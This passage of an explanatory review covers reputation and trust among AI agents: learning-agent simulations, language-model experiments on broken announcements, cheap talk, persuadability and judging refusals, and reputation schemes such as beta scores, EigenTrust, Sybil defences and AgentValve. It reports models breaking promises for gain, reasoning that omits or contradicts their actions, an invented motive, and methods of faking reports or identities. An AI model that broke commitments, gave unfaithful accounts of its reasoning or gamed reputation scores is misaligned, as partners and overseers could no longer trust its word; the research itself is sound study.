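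The learner also struggled against opponents that used stern judging. It earned 72 per cent of the reference even when Lin and colleagues gave it the opponents' exact response functions. When it had to fit its own models, it found a policy that distinguished good partners from bad in seven runs in ten. Those runs relied on 100 initial episodes in which the learner acted at random to see how others would respond. The simulation wiped reputations between episodes, but a deployed agent's experiments would go on its record.

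### Supplied rules and learned rules

The methods differ in how much of the assessment rule the agents had to work out for themselves.

| Study | Who judges | What the judge gains | How past help earns credit | Assessment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues, first version | Central authority | Nothing | Running estimates of payoff | Supplied |
| Anastassacos and colleagues, second version | Random third agent | Nothing directly | The same, plus an imagined payoff | Learned, with seeded agents |
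| Ren and colleagues | Neighbours | Better dealings with neighbours, and agreement with other judges | Reputation scales the reward | Learned, but a good score is valuable by design |
| Song and colleagues | Each agent, using gossip | Its own later payoffs | Later payoffs, sampled from play | Learned |
| Lin and colleagues | Recipient | Its own later payoffs | Calculated through models of other agents | Supplied for opponents, learned for one agent |

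Agents that learned to judge informatively mostly judged the act and ignored the circumstances, as did many of the people in Milinski's experiments. Excusing a justified refusal requires a reliable opinion of the person refused, which a population doesn't have when it is only starting to form opinions. The theory of stable rules is therefore little help in predicting which rules learners will reach. Stern judging resists invasion once a population has adopted it under public assessment, but it produced no cooperation on Ren's grid and almost none among unaided Q-learners at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.

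An operator could avoid the problem by giving agents the rule, as a marketplace does when it publishes how it calculates ratings. But the Q-learners show that agents may still not act on the rule unless some of their partners already do.

### Larger groups, newcomers and liars

These are small games, usually with two possible actions and a few dozen agents at most, except for LR2's grid. Cooperation tends to fall as the games get larger. Song and colleagues found that it dropped from 73 per cent with 10 agents to 40 per cent with 30 and 34 per cent with 60, after the same number of training steps. They suspect gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network. LR2 agents almost always cooperated when they met four random opponents per round, but did not cooperate at all when they met eight.

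Agents that train together also develop private conventions. One population may help partners labelled "good" while another helps those labelled "bad", and COOPER agents raise their opinion of a partner after refusing it. An outsider that assumed a high score had its usual meaning would misread these conventions. Software agents from different developers start out as outsiders to each other, so high cooperation within one trained population is poor evidence of how its members would treat agents from elsewhere.

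A small minority of agents can sharply reduce cooperation. When 10 per cent of the agents on Ren and colleagues' grid had rewards that left out reputation, cooperation at *T* = 1.30 fell from 82 to 35 per cent. With 30 per cent of such agents, it fell to zero. These agents were learning from their own payoffs, as a company would normally want its agent to do, and were not deceiving the others.

Song and colleagues ran a preliminary test of deception, in which agents could manipulate the scores they passed on. Cooperation fell from 73 to 47 per cent. They suggest that each agent could keep a trust score for every neighbour and lower it when the neighbour's gossip doesn't match what the agent later sees. This would catch lies about agents it later meets, but would be slower to expose a neighbour that lies only about agents it rarely meets.

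## Experiments: promises, reasons and judgments from language-model agents

The learning agents in the simulations could pass on scores but could not explain themselves. A language-model agent can promise to deliver, give a reason for refusing a customer, or judge somebody else's refusal. These statements help a buyer only if they have some connection to what agents do.

### How often agents break their announcements

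*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games that each group plays only once. In one, three fishermen each take between 0 and 5 fish from a lake. If they take more than 9 in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. The model reads the rules, its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, then chooses in private. Players are free to break their announcements, and the model's instructions are to maximise its payout.

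Shi and colleagues ran each distinct combination of announcements five times and took the model's most common choice. On average, this choice differed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios.

This rate can be compared with that of a program that ignores its own announcements. If every announcement is equally likely, the program breaks half of them in the three games with two possible actions and five in six in the three games with six, an average of two in three. GPT-5-mini deviated in 66.7 per cent of scenarios at every group size, so its announcements probably didn't influence its actions, and anyone who heard them would have learned nothing.

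Qwen3-30B deviated from its announcements least often, in 29.4 per cent of scenarios, but it may not have been more honest than the others. In one game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and scores three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If the lowest effort among the others is 2, a player that announced 5 loses 4 points by keeping its word. If it gives 2 instead, it gains 2 points and no other player's score changes. Qwen3-30B kept its announcement in at least 94 per cent of scenarios in this game, perhaps because it did not identify the benefit of deviating.

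As this example shows, breaking an announcement doesn't always do harm. Shi and colleagues sort deviations into four classes by their effects on the agent and the group, assuming the other players keep their word. The last column shows how often models deviated in each way when the game allowed it.

| Class | The agent | The group | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Is no worse off | The others announce 8 fish in total and the agent announces 2. It takes 1, which saves the lake. | 72.9% |
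| Selfish | Gains | Is worse off | The agent announces that it will pay 5 tokens into a common pot, then pays nothing. | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Is better off | The others announce 8 fish and the agent announces 2. It takes none. | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Is no better off | The others announce 8 fish and the agent announces 1. It takes 5 and the lake collapses. | 19.3% |

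The selfish class most resembles a seller that takes the money and delivers nothing. In the pot game, the organisers multiply all contributions by 1.5 and share the result equally. In a group of three, an agent that announces 5 tokens and pays none ends up 2.5 tokens better off than if it had paid, and each of the others ends up 2.5 worse off. Models differed widely around the average of 38.4 per cent. In groups of three, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B paid less than they had announced in every scenario where that was possible, while Qwen3-30B never did.

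Farrell and Rabin's theory predicts that a selfish agent will break a promise in a one-off game if it gains by doing so, and these models had instructions to act selfishly. The results therefore show that making a promise is not enough to stop most models from breaking it when they are instructed to maximise their payout, but not how a model would behave if it were also instructed to keep its word.

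The main limitation is that Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements instead of letting the models write their own. They did this so that every model would face the same temptations, and they argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. But a model that writes its own announcement might state what it already intends to do, or choose an announcement to mislead the others, and this experiment can't show how often either happens.

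### Messages in repeated games

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, write their own messages. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Half of the 19,200 pairs played without messages. In the other half, each agent wrote one sentence before every round and read its partner's sentence before choosing. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one called Harmony, in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does.

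Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised cooperation from 59 to 82 per cent of choices. The average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 per round. Two agents that always cooperated would each earn 3.

Without messages, agents switched actions strangely often. An agent choosing at random every round would switch at most half the time, but two of the models, Qwen and Granite, switched more than 90 per cent of the time. In Harmony, both Qwen agents changed their action after every round in 591 of 600 pairs, although neither could gain by leaving cooperation. Lorè and colleagues suggest that a tendency to avoid repeating the last action would fit this pattern. Much of the average effect of messages came from reducing this unusually frequent switching, which fell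 by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, compared with only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

To find out how the messages worked, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different text before each decision and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 13 points compared with no message, while an irrelevant text about the colours of sky and grass reduced it by 7. For Falcon, the irrelevant text reduced switching as much as the real message did. So some of the reduction came from the mere presence of text rather than from information about the partner's intentions.

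But the models did respond to their partners' messages. In another set of replays, the partner wrote that it intended to seek either mutual benefit or the highest score for itself. When the partner had just cooperated, Gemma's expected switching was 12 points higher with the selfish message than with the cooperative one. When the partner had just defected, it was 24 points lower with the selfish message. This suggests that Gemma interpreted the message in light of the partner's last move.

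The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. In Shi and colleagues' games, nobody can respond to a broken announcement. In a ten-round game, a cheated partner can defect in the next round, so direct reciprocity gives an agent a reason to keep cooperating. Agents that write their own messages can also announce what they were going to do anyway. Writing a message might make an agent more likely to follow its plan, but the replays offer little support for this. Qwen's own latest message reduced expected switching by 5 points, less than the irrelevant text did.

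An agent can behave steadily without being honest. One that promises to cooperate before every round but always defects never switches, while one that alternates between cooperating and defecting, and truthfully announces each action, switches every round. The switching rate doesn't compare messages with actions, so a partner can't use it to judge how far to believe a message. To measure that, researchers would have to let agents write their own promises and check each against the action that follows, in both single and repeated games.

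### Whether written reasoning explains a choice

If an agent's written reasoning showed how it reached its decision, a partner who could read it would have better evidence than a promise. Shi and colleagues collected the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements and had another model, GPT-5.1, rate each from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the reasoning doesn't mention the announcement, and a score of 2 means it mentions the announcement but not that the action differs. Higher scores require some acknowledgement of the difference, from neutral phrases such as "changing mind" to explicit thoughts about what others can observe.

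The third column of the table combines scores 1 and 2. The last column shows how often all five runs of the same scenario produced the same action.

| Model | Deviated from announcement | Reasoning did not acknowledge it | All five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 29% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 56% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 47% | 61% |
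| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 85% | 67% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 47% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 70% | 22% |

About 54 per cent of the reasoning texts contained no acknowledgement of the broken announcement. Shi and colleagues say that most promise-breaking went unacknowledged in the majority of models, but by this count that holds for only four of the nine. How often a model acknowledged breaking its announcements also had little to do with how often it broke them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-nano broke theirs about equally often, but an acknowledgement appeared in the reasoning for 71 per cent of Claude's cases and only 11 per cent of GPT-5-nano's. A partner who finds no sign of a broken promise in an agent's reasoning therefore has only weak evidence that the agent will keep its promise.

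Shi and colleagues conclude that most of these models were pursuing payoffs without reflecting on their promises, rather than deliberately deceiving anyone. Their evidence can't rule out deception that the models didn't put into words. They also note that some companies, including OpenAI, filter their models' reasoning before releasing it, which might partly explain why the two smaller GPT-5 models appeared so unaware.

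Two of the published examples raise a more basic problem, which is that the recorded action contradicts the agent's reasoning. In one, Qwen3-30B had announced that it would take no fish. It wrote that taking more would violate its promise and concluded that taking none was best, but its recorded action was to take 5. Unless this is a recording error, a partner who relied on the reasoning would have wrongly expected it to take none.

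In the other example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's announcement was also 0, and it took 5. It said it had announced 0 to encourage the others to catch more, but it invented this motive, because the experimenters had chosen the announcement. The prompt asked for an action and then a brief reason, so some of these texts may be explanations that the models wrote after choosing.

Reading an agent's reasoning could still help a partner detect a defector that writes openly about exploiting others. But if agents start losing business because of what their reasoning reveals, their operators will have a motive to hide or edit it. A defector can then adapt its reasoning to its audience, as it can its other statements.

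### How easily one model trusts another

In several of the reasoning texts published by Shi and colleagues, models that broke their own announcements assume that the other players kept theirs. They write of fish that the others have "already caught", although the prompt gives only what the others announced.

*Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether friendly conversation makes models more trusting. The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, with the same model playing both sides of each conversation. Some pairs made small talk for three turns, some were given a prewritten friendly exchange, and in others one agent's instructions described an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration. None of these gave the agent independent evidence that its partner was reliable.

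Buyl and colleagues then measured trust in three ways. They asked the agent 18 questions from a psychological scale of trust in close relationships, offered it investment games with budgets of up to $100,000, and tested how often its partner could change the agent's mind on contentious questions. The partner's argument on each contentious question was the same in every condition, so any difference in how often it persuaded the agent had to come from the earlier conversation or instructions.

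All of the trust-building methods made the models easier to persuade. But the measures of trust generally correlated only weakly, and some correlations were strongly negative. After friendly conversation, for example, DeepSeek's questionnaire answers hardly changed and it invested less when the stakes were high, yet it became much easier to persuade. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's stated trust in a partner to judge how vulnerable it is to persuasion by that partner.

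These results also suggest that models are poor judges of one another's reasons, since an argument deserves the same weight whether or not small talk comes before it. An agent that responds to small talk will accept worse arguments from anyone friendly, including defectors.

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. All three passed money to a partner even without instructions to be generous, but their reactions to the partner's actions often looked random. An agent that trusts at first but does not reliably adjust to its partner's conduct is easy to exploit. The results are weak evidence about how current agents respond to strangers, because the models are now old and each played both roles itself.

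### Similarity as a signal

An agent might have more reason to trust a partner that is a copy of itself. If two copies always make the same choice in the donation game, they either both help and earn 2 each, or both refuse and earn nothing. If instead they choose alike with probability *s*, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's expects 3*s* − 1 from cooperating and 3(1 − *s*) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *s* is above 2/3, or in general above (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). Some decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice does not cause its partner's.

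Even if the reasoning is sound, copies of a model may not make the same choice often enough. Five runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same scenario agreed 93 per cent of the time, but five runs of Qwen3-30B agreed only 22 per cent (see the table of reasoning scores). These runs used identical prompts, whereas a buyer and a seller have different roles and instructions. In tests by Ou and colleagues, telling a model to play selfishly or unselfishly changed the choices made more than switching to another company's model did. An agent may therefore learn less about a partner's likely conduct from the name of its model than from the instructions its operator has written.

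Agents with the same habit don't always make the same choice either. In Harmony, 591 Qwen pairs alternated perfectly between cooperating and defecting. In 434 of them, both agents made the same choice each round, while in the other 157, one agent cooperated whenever the other defected.

Similarity alone doesn't seem to have much effect on how far models trust a partner. When Buyl and colleagues told some agents only that they were talking to another AI, trust did not increase. Describing a specific relationship raised trust more. But being an AI is a much looser similarity than being a copy, so an agent told that its partner runs the same model with the same instructions might respond differently.

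A partner can claim to be a copy even if it isn't, so an agent that wants to rely on similarity needs a way to verify both the partner's model and its instructions. But operators may want to keep the instructions secret.

### Judging conduct in groups

A language model can also act as judge, for example by deciding whether to count a seller's refusal against it. Earlier studies of language models and indirect reciprocity, including *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025), covered interactions between pairs. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers groups, where judgments are harder because an agent cannot withhold help from one member without withholding it from everyone.

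In the main model, three agents meet and each decides whether to pay 1 into a pot. All three then share *R* times the pot equally. If *R* is 2 and all three pay, each gains 1. If one defects, it gains about 1.33 and the two that paid gain about 0.33 each.

An assessment rule for this game has to cover 12 situations, because there are two possible actions, two possible reputations for the agent and three combinations of reputations for its partners. That allows 4,096 rules. Wei and colleagues found 128 that sustain high levels of cooperation even when the gains from cooperating are small. These rules agree on five verdicts:

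- Contributing when both partners are good earns an agent a good reputation, whether its own was good or bad before.
- Refusing when both partners are good earns it a bad reputation, again whatever its own was before.
- A good agent that refuses when exactly one partner is bad keeps its good reputation.

The first two points each cover two situations, so the points fix five verdicts. The other seven can each take either value, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. Wei and colleagues summarise the principle as "all good, help; one bad, halt" and show that it gives the leading eight in groups of two.

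They describe this principle as necessary and sufficient for cooperation, but other rules can also work when cooperating is more profitable. When *R* is 2, they find 656 stable combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule. When *R* falls to 1.1, only the 128 that follow the principle remain stable.

When a single partner is bad, the good agents can leave it with nothing by no longer contributing, though this seems harsh because it also hurts the good partner. If they keep contributing, the defector earns 1.33, more than the 1 it would earn by contributing too, and defection spreads.

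The rule probably does more harm in larger groups. If 95 per cent of agents have good reputations, both of an agent's partners in a group of three will have good reputations about 90 per cent of the time, but all nine partners in a group of ten will have them only 63 per cent of the time. A few mistaken bad reputations could therefore stop many large groups from cooperating. In the model, everyone also shares one opinion of each agent, and private disagreement would make the problem worse.

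Under 12 of the 128 rules, cooperation can fail to recover once too many agents have bad reputations. These rules make it hard or impossible for a bad agent to regain a good reputation when good partners are scarce, so almost everyone can end up with a bad reputation. Wei and colleagues find that this happens only if observers mistakenly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones.

### How language models judge a refusal

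Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in the three-player game, with 50 runs for each situation. They called the actions X and Y so that words such as "defect" would not influence the answers. When given only the basic facts, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, whatever the partners' reputations, which is in effect image scoring.

The researchers then added guidance to the prompt. In one version they described the common features of the leading eight, and in another they stated that the rule should sustain cooperation and resist free riders. Both versions made the models more likely to approve of a refusal, especially when both partners were bad. But when a good agent refused a bad partner, the models excused the refusal in only a minority of runs.

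Wei and colleagues call such judges overly forgiving because they approve of helping defectors. The judges are also too strict with agents that refuse to help defectors. If a marketplace used one of these models to assign reputations, a good agent that stopped paying into a pot because of a known defector would usually lose its good reputation. Agents concerned about their records would therefore keep paying, and the defector would keep collecting its 1.33.

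Image scoring did best under private assessment in the simulations by Pires and Santos when no artificial agent took part, so it is not the wrong rule everywhere. But a model that judges for a whole marketplace is closer to public assessment. The experiment covers only two models and one stylised game, and each model gives its verdict without seeing the consequences. Still, the results show that telling a model the purpose of a rule may not be enough for it to work out the right verdicts, so a marketplace would be safer supplying the verdict for each situation.

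### Punishment as evidence of character

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested whether language-model agents treat punishment as a sign of trustworthiness, as people did in the 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues. An agent running on GPT-4o saw someone keep $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that person. A second agent then learned whether the first had punished, and decided how much money to entrust to it.

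The basic agents punished every time, so the decision revealed nothing about any particular agent. When Cross and colleagues gave the agents different personalities, some chose not to punish. The agents deciding whom to trust still sent similar amounts to punishers and non-punishers. They sent punishers 22 per cent more only when the prompt also asked them to consider what their partner was like and how it might respond.

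These agents had the relevant fact but did not use it until the prompt directed their attention to the partner. A buyer's agent might likewise ignore a seller's full record, so an operator can't assume that supplying the record is enough.

Cross and colleagues also found that agents punished less often when nobody would learn of it, though a substantial amount of punishment remained. They conclude that concern for reputation and moral motives both contribute to punishment. But the researchers had added components until the agents' behaviour matched the published human results, so the match is not independent evidence that the agents reason as people do. GPT-4o's training data may also have included descriptions of the original experiment. The remaining punishment could come from a settled disposition to punish, or from imitation of how people in such stories usually behave.

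## Trust scores and lasting identities for artificial agents

A language-model agent may overlook a seller's record even when it can see it, so a marketplace may turn reports about each seller into a score. That score can mislead if the reports are false or if the software behind the seller's name has changed since the reports came in.

### From reports to a score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple formula. A central service counts the good and bad reports about an agent and calculates

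score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

An agent's score is its number of good reports plus 1, divided by its total number of reports plus 2. The score estimates the chance that the agent's next deal will go well. An agent with no reports scores 0.5, and one with eight good reports and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. Without the added 1 and 2, a single good report would produce a perfect score. An agent with 80 good reports and 26 bad ones also scores 0.75, but that estimate is much more certain, so a careful buyer should also look at the number of reports.

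An agent may change over time, so Jøsang and Ismail give older reports less weight. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, each new report reduces the weight of every earlier one by 10 per cent. A seller that delivers 50 orders and then fails ten in a row scores 0.82 without forgetting and 0.37 with it. However, forgetting also prevents even a seller that never fails from scoring above 0.92, because its past successes keep losing weight.

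The service can also give more weight to reports on expensive deals, so that an agent can't earn a high score from trivial sales. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

The formula assumes that reports are independent. If the seller with a score of 0.75 invents 20 good reports, its score rises to 29/32, or about 0.91. One defence is to discount each report according to the reporter's own record. Suppose a reporter with eight good reports and two bad ones submits ten good reports about a seller. Under Jøsang and Ismail's discounting formula, these count as only 2.5 good reports. Reports from a reporter with no record have no weight, so the seller can't raise its score by inventing 20 new reporters.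 But no reporter has a record at the start, so the service has to decide whose reports to believe first.

### Weighing reporters by their own standing

In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed a way to calculate every agent's standing at once, designed for file-sharing networks in which some computers offered fake files. Each agent rates every other agent by subtracting its bad experiences with that agent from its good ones, counting negative results as zero. It then scales its ratings so that they add up to 1, which stops a liar from giving an accomplice an arbitrarily high rating. An agent's standing is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the standing of the agent that gave it.

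The calculation gives everyone the same score at first and repeats until the scores stop changing. Suppose Ada has had equally good dealings with Ben and Cleo, Ben has had good dealings only with Ada, and Cleo only with Ben.

| Agent | Source of its standing | Final standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | All of Ben's | 0.4 |
| Ben | Half of Ada's and all of Cleo's | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Cleo | Half of Ada's | 0.2 |

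Two agents praise Ben and only one praises Ada, but Ben and Ada end up with equal trust scores because Ada's praise comes from Ben, whose opinion counts for more than Cleo's.

Now suppose that Ben and Cleo are accomplices who praise only each other, and that Ada's only good experience was one purchase from Ben. Her standing passes to the accomplices and never comes back, so she ends up with zero. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues choose a few pre-trusted agents, such as the network's designers, and give them a fixed share of the standing in every round of the calculation. If Ada is pre-trusted and this share is 20 per cent, she ends up with 0.2, Ben with about 0.44 and Cleo with about 0.36. If she had never had a good experience with either of them, both would have zero. The accomplices gain so much from one honest sale because Ada has praised nobody else. In a large network, that sale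 would give them only a small part of her standing.

In simulations, the method reduced bad downloads even when 70 per cent of the computers were colluding. It depends on keeping colluders out of the pre-trusted group. It also assumes that agents that provide genuine files will probably rate others honestly, which is less plausible in a market, where a seller can deliver every order and still gain by lying about its competitors.

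Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are only relative. If every seller in a market is poor, one of them still ranks first. A buyer can therefore use the ratings to choose between sellers but not to decide whether any of them is worth paying. The ratings an agent gives also don't distinguish a stranger from a known cheat, since both get zero.

### What free identities make impossible

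Inventing reporters is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities to influence a reputation. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined whether agents could detect false identities without a central authority. The only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties is to set a task that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest agent can still pass as 1,000 agents. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of agents by reusing the same computer.

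Existing members could instead vouch for newcomers, but an attacker can exploit that too. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker that already has three accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one ordinary computer can gain extra identities. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement of 50 vouchers, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of 50 and pass as 20 agents.

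Douceur concludes that without a central authority, a large system can rule out Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, only under unrealistic conditions. All parties would need nearly equal resources and would have to test all identities at the same moment. The first condition fails because companies that run software agents can rent thousands of computers. An authority that certifies each identity could solve the problem, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that in practice somebody would have to check by hand or in person that nobody gets two certificates. The authority would also have to find and cancel stolen certificates.

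Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that some scoring rules can't resist false identities. In Traupman's summary, a system is vulnerable if its scores depend only on the pattern of reports and not on which agents made them. An attacker can invent a false copy of every real agent and have the copies make the same reports about each other as the real agents do. The copy of the most trusted agent then has the same pattern of reports as the original, so it gets the same score.

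EigenTrust without pre-trusted agents is vulnerable to false identities. A rule can avoid this weakness by measuring trust from the position of a particular agent, because an attacker can't copy that agent's experience. Cheng and Friedman proved that some rules of this kind resist false identities. But treating agents differently is not enough by itself, and *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) sets out stricter requirements for networks in which agents do work for one another.

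False identities also let a cheat escape its record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies markets in which anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. Much cooperation can survive there if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established agents.

The donation game from earlier shows why this works. Two established agents that help each other earn 2 each per round, and one that cheats earns 3. If newcomers got full trust, an agent could cheat under a fresh name and earn 3 every round. Suppose instead that newcomers must help in their first round without receiving help, and so lose 1. An agent that cheats gains an extra 1 now, but when it returns under a new name it loses 1 instead of earning 2, which leaves it 3 worse off in that round. Cheating therefore earns less on average than helping if the chance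 of another round is above 1/3.

Honest newcomers face the same treatment, so one that stays for ten rounds earns 17 instead of 20. Friedman and Resnick prove that when agents can replace their names and sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation in a large population. An entry fee would let agents trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out honest agents that expect to earn little.

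### Limiting the loss

A market can also limit how much a dishonest seller could take, however good its score. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this idea to payments between software agents. Each agent trusts others up to a set amount of money per link. A buyer can pay a seller only if one or more chains of these links can together carry the full price.

Suppose honest agents have extended only two links to an attacker's group, each with a limit of $10. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group must use one of these links, so at most $20 is at risk at any moment. The attacker can create thousands of agents and declare unlimited trust among them, but this doesn't raise the limit on either link. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the amount at risk stayed the same. Under two simple alternatives, one that added up positive reports and one that added up the value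 of the deals they described, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

A payment goes through the following steps:

1. The buyer or a separate service finds a route of trust links to the seller.
2. A contract on a blockchain checks the route, sends the money to the seller and reserves the same amount on every link. Other payments can't use the reserved amount.
3. If the buyer reports success, the contract releases the reservation and adds the price to the buyer's direct trust in the seller.
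4. If the buyer reports failure, the reserved amount is lost from every link on the route.
5. If the buyer reports nothing before a deadline, the contract releases the reservation without adding any trust.

The network still needs a set of agents that everyone assumes to be honest, like EigenTrust's pre-trusted agents. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from one of them, so ten false sellers that pay $1 each get no more trust in total than one that pays $10.

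A malicious buyer can also do damage by falsely reporting that honest sellers failed. If routes are limited to six links, attackers can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents for each dollar they have paid to honest agents.

Zhang and colleagues note that the limit applies only to the risk at one moment, so losses can add up over time. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract restores the trust and the seller can cheat again. An attacker can also earn more trust by delivering 100 one-dollar orders to the same buyer, which praises each one. The buyer's direct trust in the seller grows to at least $100, so the seller can then take a single $100 order and keep the money. AgentValve makes false identities much less useful, but a seller can still behave well until cheating is worthwhile.

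The protection also blocks honest trade when agents don't yet know many others. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum payments and tested 100 requests. The system approved only half, even with generous limits on the length and number of routes. With the same limits, it approved every request on a larger simulated network with more links per agent. Approving a payment over a single direct link cost about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, so a buyer making an average x402 payment of 24 cents might spend nearly as much on protection as on the purchase.

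*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol in which an honest user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the average number of interactions per user, so the loss per interaction shrinks as users deal with one another more. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups disagree about what counts as good service. The protocol limits the damage per malicious user, so a market would presumably still have to control how many accounts one attacker could create.

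### When the software behind a name changes

An operator can keep an agent's name and good record while replacing its model, rewriting its instructions or giving it new tools.

Suppose a seller has delivered 98 orders without a failure. The beta formula gives it a score of 0.99. A buyer that must pay 100 in advance for goods worth 120 expects to gain 18.8. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator has secretly replaced the seller with a program that will keep the money. The chance of delivery falls to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, and the expected gain falls to 6.9. Without the risk of replacement, a seller would need only seven deliveries and no failures to score 0.89.

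A longer record can't make up for this, because the chance of delivery can never exceed 90 per cent. If the goods were worth only 110, the buyer would need a 91 per cent chance to break even, so it should refuse. If the replacement were an unfamiliar program that delivers half the time, the expected gain on goods worth 120 would be 12.9. Forgetting old reports doesn't help if the operator replaced the program last night, because all the reports are about the earlier one.

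Copying causes a different problem by letting several agents use one good record at the same time. Suppose a seller can gain 100 by cheating once but would then lose future business worth 500, so it has good reason to stay honest. If ten copies share its record, each can cheat one buyer before any of the buyers reports it. The operator gains 1,000 and still loses only 500. A marketplace could prevent this by limiting the total value of orders open under one name, as AgentValve does when it reserves trust for each payment.

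Thousands of agents may run on the same model. This can help a buyer, because one agent's record provides some evidence about the others. But a trick that works on one of them may work on all of them, so splitting orders among ten such sellers may not reduce the risk. Similarly, if 20 reviewing agents share a model that overlooks a certain kind of faulty data, all 20 may honestly praise the same bad seller.

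### Whose reputation it should be

A marketplace has to decide whether to keep records for the model, the configured agent (a model together with its instructions and tools), the operator or the legal owner.

| Record kept for | What it helps predict | Who suffers from a bad record | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Habits that its copies share | The developer and everyone else using the model | Each agent's instructions and tools |
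| Configured agent | How this agent will act if nothing changes | Nobody, if the operator can replace the agent cheaply | A change of model or instructions |
| Operator | How carefully it runs and supervises its agents | The operator, across all its agents | Other names that the same operator uses |
| Legal owner | Whether anyone can pay compensation | The person or company that owns the agent | The real owner, behind a company set up for the purpose |

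A record of how an agent has behaved under its current configuration, including its model and instructions, gives the most direct evidence of what it will do. Ou and colleagues found that an agent's instructions can matter more than its model. But such a record is a weak deterrent, because the agent is software and loses nothing if its operator deletes it.

Keeping one record for an operator deters cheating better than keeping a separate record for each of its agents. Suppose an operator runs 20 agents under separate names, each with future business worth 30, and one agent has a chance to cheat for 50. If each agent has its own record, the operator loses that agent's 30 and still comes out 20 ahead, but if they all share one record, it risks losing business worth 600. The disadvantage of a shared record is that a new, untested agent starts with the operator's good reputation.

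A marketplace could show buyers both how an operator's agents have behaved overall and how many deals the current version of a particular agent has completed. Buyers could then give an established operator some credit for a new version without treating that version as fully tested.

A trust record for the model spreads the consequences of cheating too widely to be the main record. If one operator tells its agent to cheat, honest operators using the same model would lose business, while the dishonest operator could switch to another model. A model's record is more useful for faults that appear under many different operators.

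### Identifiers and proof of what is running

A marketplace needs identifiers that distinguish an agent from its model and its operator, so that their records stay separate. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, linked to information that others can look up before dealing with that instance. They compared this to aircraft, where an identifier can refer to one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. Similarly, a buyer could combine an agent's short record with its model's longer one.

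*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) extends the proposal to shared systems outside the agents. They would link actions to agents, their users or other parties, influence how agents interact, and help people detect and repair harm.

Zhang and colleagues describe three registries in the ERC-8004 standard. One holds identities, another holds feedback, and a third lets agents ask for independent checks of their work. In live registries, the median cost of manipulating feedback to push a score past a chosen trust threshold is between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

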